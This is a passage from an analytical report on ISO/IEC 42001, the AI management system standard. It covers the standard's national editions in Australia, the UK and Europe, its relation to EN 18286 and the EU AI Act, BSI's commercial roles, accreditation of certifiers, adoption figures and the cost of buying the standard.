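Committee IT-043, which follows SC 42 for Australia, was responsible for the Australian edition. Standards Australia's catalogue entry, *Information technology* (2024), lists that edition as identical to the international standard. Because the adoption was identical, nobody could use the Australian draft, DR AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, to change a requirement. At that stage, a company that disliked a clause could only oppose adoption altogether. To change the clause, it would have had to persuade IT-043 while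 SC 42 was still voting on the international text.

Australia adopted the standard as AS ISO/IEC 42001, alongside the national editions of older management standards such as AS ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. This makes contracts and policy slightly easier to write, because a department that already asks its suppliers for AS ISO/IEC 27001 can add AS ISO/IEC 42001 to the same clause. Until a contract or policy requires the standard, an Australian company has the same legal duties as before, and a company that already follows the international edition doesn't need to change anything.

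When Standards Australia (2024) announced the adoption, it said it expected the standard to be the key one for AI governance "in Australia and internationally". It also told companies that following the standard would reduce development costs and ensure regulatory compliance. It gave no evidence that costs would fall, and the promise of compliance is too strong because the standard's drafters wrote it independently of any particular country's law.

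### Promoting the Australian edition

Standards Australia then had to promote the standard. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, it joined the government's National AI Centre in launching the Responsible AI Network, which offers businesses guidance, tools and training. It also posted recorded workshops online on subjects including AI terminology, the standards process and the use of large language models. With the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, it offered an online module on AS ISO/IEC 42001. Students who finish the module receive a certificate of completion, which is easy to confuse with certification but does not show how their employer manages AI.

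This is much the same mix of training and events as the UK Hub offers, but there is less information about who used it. Standards Australia's account gives no attendance figures.

Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event* reproduces the questions and answers from a webinar led by Harm Ellens, a consultant and member of IT-043. Someone asked what proportion of Australian businesses were ready to adopt the standard. The answer, based on anecdotes, was in the "low single-digit percentage points" and referred to organisations that expected US or EU regulation to affect them. Several financial organisations and some makers of medical devices were working towards the standard, but no pharmaceutical companies were doing so yet.

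If those anecdotes are right, foreign law did more than the Australian edition to create early demand. According to the webinar, companies would probably find the start hardest, because they had to list all the AI they already used. ATB Financial had the same difficulty in the Canadian trial. A handbook for small firms was in preparation.

### Editions in other countries

European countries took longer to publish a shared edition. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, adopted the text as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 through their joint AI committee, JTC 21. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), as listed in the Irish standards shop, links it to British, Dutch, Irish and Swedish editions. Slovenia's standards body, SIST, closed its public enquiry on 4 February 2026 and published the Slovenian edition on 7 May, about a month before its deadline, according to its entry *Information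 technology* (2026).

| Country | National edition | Published | Relation to the source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 16 February 2024 | Identical to the international edition |
| UK | BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, which replaced BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 2026 | No technical differences |
| Slovenia | SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | 7 May 2026 | Adopts the European edition |
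| Ireland | I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | 2026 | Listed as equivalent to the European edition |
| Netherlands | NEN-EN-ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | 2026 | Listed as identical to the European edition |

Members of CEN and CENELEC have to publish European standards as national ones, and BSI is still a member although the UK has left the EU. The four European rows therefore do not represent separate decisions that the standard was worth adopting, and a long list of national editions can reflect a single vote.

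The European adoption also explains why BSI withdrew the first British edition in March 2026. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026) page, the new edition makes no changes to the requirements or guidance, and customers who own the old edition and bought the new one by mistake can ask for a refund.

### Why the EU wrote another standard

A European standard, marked "EN", has a role under the EU AI Act only if it is a harmonised standard and the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. In *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), a briefing published the month after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, the law firm DLA Piper expected the standard to gain that status. ISO/IEC 42001 was later adopted as a European standard, but JTC 21 wrote a different document, EN 18286, to support Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers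 of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system.

In *EN 18286*, three BSI employees, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 item by item. They found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 to match the article's requirements for a strategy for complying with the Act, reports of serious incidents, or communication with authorities. Their finding on incidents is slightly too harsh, since the standard includes guidance on communicating incidents and on external reporting, but it does not contain the Act's specific duty to report serious incidents to the authorities.

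On other subjects, they found that ISO/IEC 42001 partly meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. It has controls for data, for example, but an organisation selects which controls to apply, whereas Article 17 of the Act requires procedures for managing data. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to evaluate its own performance, but the Act requires a provider to keep monitoring each high-risk system after it goes on sale.

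Most of these differences arise because the two standards cover different things. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how an organisation governs AI. Under EN 18286, the provider must define a set of AI systems and keep evidence for each from design to retirement. "Quality" in EN 18286 means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than satisfying customers. The Act regulates products, and a company with sensible policies and a competent AI committee could still have one with inadequate technical documentation.

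Work on ISO/IEC 42001 can still help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Naderi and colleagues judge the overlap to be high in leadership, planning, staff competence and internal review. According to BSI's page *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), companies with an existing AI management system can use a mapping between it and the Act's obligations.

The small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would need this mapping if it had customers in the EU. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act treats such software as high-risk. The relevant obligations apply from 2 December 2027. The firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might satisfy the bank that asked for it, but to meet Article 17 the firm would still need to write a compliance strategy, set up incident reporting and assemble evidence about the ranking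 software itself. It might not need another certificate, because according to Lewis and colleagues, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, with remote biometric identification as the exception.

The public enquiry on EN 18286 ended in January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. The Commission then cited it, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). When BSI published the British edition on 23 July, its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) prematurely described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity". Two days earlier, BSI's presenters had told an audience that the Commission had not yet cited it.

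The presumption covers only the requirements that EN 18286 addresses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act and part of a larger set that will cover subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues reported that CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the delayed drafts by the end of the year.

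Attendees at the Australian webinar therefore heard a misleading answer when they were told that the EU's AI Act requires companies to follow ISO/IEC 42001, or standards like it, for high-risk uses. The Act does not require anyone to follow a harmonised standard, since a provider may show compliance in another way, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not the standard for Article 17 in any case. An Australian exporter that paid for a certificate because of that answer would have made a useful start, but might have mistaken the certificate for legal protection.

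### When accreditation began

A certificate is more credible if an accreditation body has checked the certifier. In the UK, this check came almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), a BSI press release dated 25 November, announced that UKAS and the Dutch accreditor, RvA, had accredited BSI for the standard.

BSI's accreditation was the first that UKAS granted for ISO/IEC 42001, but some reports exaggerated the milestone. *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification*, an article from the British trade body BMTA, called it the world's first accreditation for the standard. The Standards Council of Canada had announced its accreditation of MHM Advisory two months earlier.

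UKAS assessed BSI's technical capability and management during and after a pilot, under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Its announcement does not mention ISO/IEC 42006, the additional standard for AI certifiers that the Canadian programme uses. The work includes witnessed assessments, in which an accreditor watches a certifier's auditors at a client's premises. By September 2025, UKAS was conducting these in the UK, the US, China and India. Its first group had seven certifiers, including BSI, Intertek and the American firm Schellman, and twelve more had applied in a second group. LRQA, another of the seven, has since announced its accreditation.

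Before then, firms were already selling certificates. BSI warned in its press release of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. It had a commercial interest in saying so, having just become accredited, but the concern is reasonable. An unaccredited certifier may have done a thorough audit, but its client's customers would have had no good way to find out. So a bank that receives an early certificate from a supplier should ask whether any accreditor, British or foreign, had approved the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 when it issued the certificate. Otherwise, the bank has only the certifier's word for the quality of the audit.

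The accreditation project fitted a wider government policy of building up an industry of independent firms that check AI. Ministers set out this policy in the *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, released on 3 September 2025. According to UKAS, the government promised to professionalise the field, strengthen skills frameworks, improve information sharing and launch the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which now includes NPL's measurement centre. UKAS valued the UK's AI assurance market at £1 billion and hoped it would grow to several times that.

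The government wants the policy to protect the public through assurance and also to help the assurance industry grow. These aims can conflict, because the industry can grow by selling certificates that give buyers very little information.

### BSI's several businesses

BSI has a role in almost every part of this market. It holds the UK's seat in ISO, runs the committee that decides how the UK votes on AI standards, and helped to found the Hub that promotes them. It sells copies of ISO/IEC 42001 and courses on it, and certifies companies that follow it. It also tests AI models, and in November 2025 it was seeking approval as a "notified body", an organisation that carries out compulsory assessments under EU law.

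The concern is that each activity creates customers for the next. BSI's July 2026 webinar on EN 18286 shows how closely these activities are connected. The three speakers audited clients or developed certification programmes. They explained the Act and the new standard, recommended that companies compare their existing systems with the standard, and then invited the audience to ask about standards, training, testing and certification.

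At one point the slides also overstated the need for BSI's services by stating that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU would have to undergo a third-party assessment. According to Lewis and colleagues, however, most providers outside the areas covered by existing product law may assess themselves. The mistake may be innocent, but it could lead a small company to pay for an assessment that the law does not require.

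BSI cites its accreditation in response to the fear that it will pass a client because the client has also bought its training. This is a good answer, since UKAS has examined whether BSI audits competently, consistently and impartially, and could withdraw its approval. Competition also helps, because a company that distrusts the arrangement can read BSI's edition of the standard and hire LRQA to do the audit. However, LRQA also offers training and gap analysis alongside certification.

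Accreditation does less to address the worry about influence. When UKAS approves BSI as a certifier, it does not judge whether BSI's commercial interests affect which standards the UK supports or how BSI describes them to the public. UKAS has also become involved in promoting AI standards through the Hub. These are reasons to be careful with BSI's statements about how much companies need ISO/IEC 42001 and how many of them want it, though they are not evidence that BSI has distorted a standard.

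### How many organisations use the standard

In a survey BSI published in October 2025, 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001.

The figure is better read as a sign that many executives have heard of the standard, or are willing to say they have, than as evidence that a quarter of companies follow it. "Taking steps" could mean anything from downloading a leaflet to booking an audit. Respondents were reporting on their own organisations, and some may have guessed optimistically. The press release doesn't state how many people BSI surveyed or how it chose them, and BSI sells the standard.

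The gap between BSI's 26% and the "low single-digit" estimate from the Australian webinar could be entirely due to the different questions behind them, so it doesn't show that adoption soared. The webinar estimate was based on one set of anecdotes about Australian businesses, while BSI asked leaders around the world about any movement towards alignment.

The nineteen certifiers in UKAS's two groups are firmer evidence of demand, because preparing for accreditation takes money and staff time, so these firms must have expected customers. But the number of certifiers doesn't show how many clients they have, since one might have hundreds and another only two.

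A count of valid accredited certificates would be more informative, though it would miss organisations that follow the standard without certification. It would also need to indicate what each certificate covers, because one may apply to a single department of a large company and another to the whole of a small one.

### Paying to read the standard

Anyone who wants to follow ISO/IEC 42001 must normally buy it first. Standards Australia lists its edition at A$242.18 including tax, for a single-user licence that cannot be shared. The full price of the British edition is £322, according to BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2026) page.

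The Australian and British editions of ISO/IEC 42001 contain the same requirements, so a British buyer can save money by buying the Australian one. The retailer Intertek Inform sells it for £105.68 before VAT, about a third of BSI's price, though BSI recommends its own edition for organisations that operate in or with the UK.

Even £322 is a minor expense for a company about to spend months on an AI management system, though the total grows because ISO/IEC 42001 leads readers to other standards. Ellens told the audience that ISO/IEC 5338 would help technical staff with the AI life cycle, ISO/IEC 23894 would help with risk assessment, and ISO/IEC 38507 deals with governance. The price matters most to people who will never seek a certificate, such as a charity that wants to know what a certified company has promised, or a job applicant rejected by the ranking software.

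Standards bodies have a serious argument for charging for standards. They don't pay the experts who write the text, but somebody has to organise the committees and check the drafts, and Lewis and colleagues note that sales help fund this work. If the income disappeared, governments or large companies would have to replace it, and companies that paid for the committees might expect more say in them.

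The argument is weaker when a standard becomes part of the law. In case C-588/21 P, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, because people should be able to read the rules that protect them. ISO and the IEC responded with a legal challenge, T-631/24, which left the future of the sales model uncertain. The court's reasoning applies naturally to EN 18286, which now has legal effects, but less easily to ISO/IEC 42001 while that standard remains voluntary. If a government made AS ISO/IEC 42001 a condition of its contracts, bidders would have to pay A$242.18 to read the terms, and the case for free access would be much stronger.
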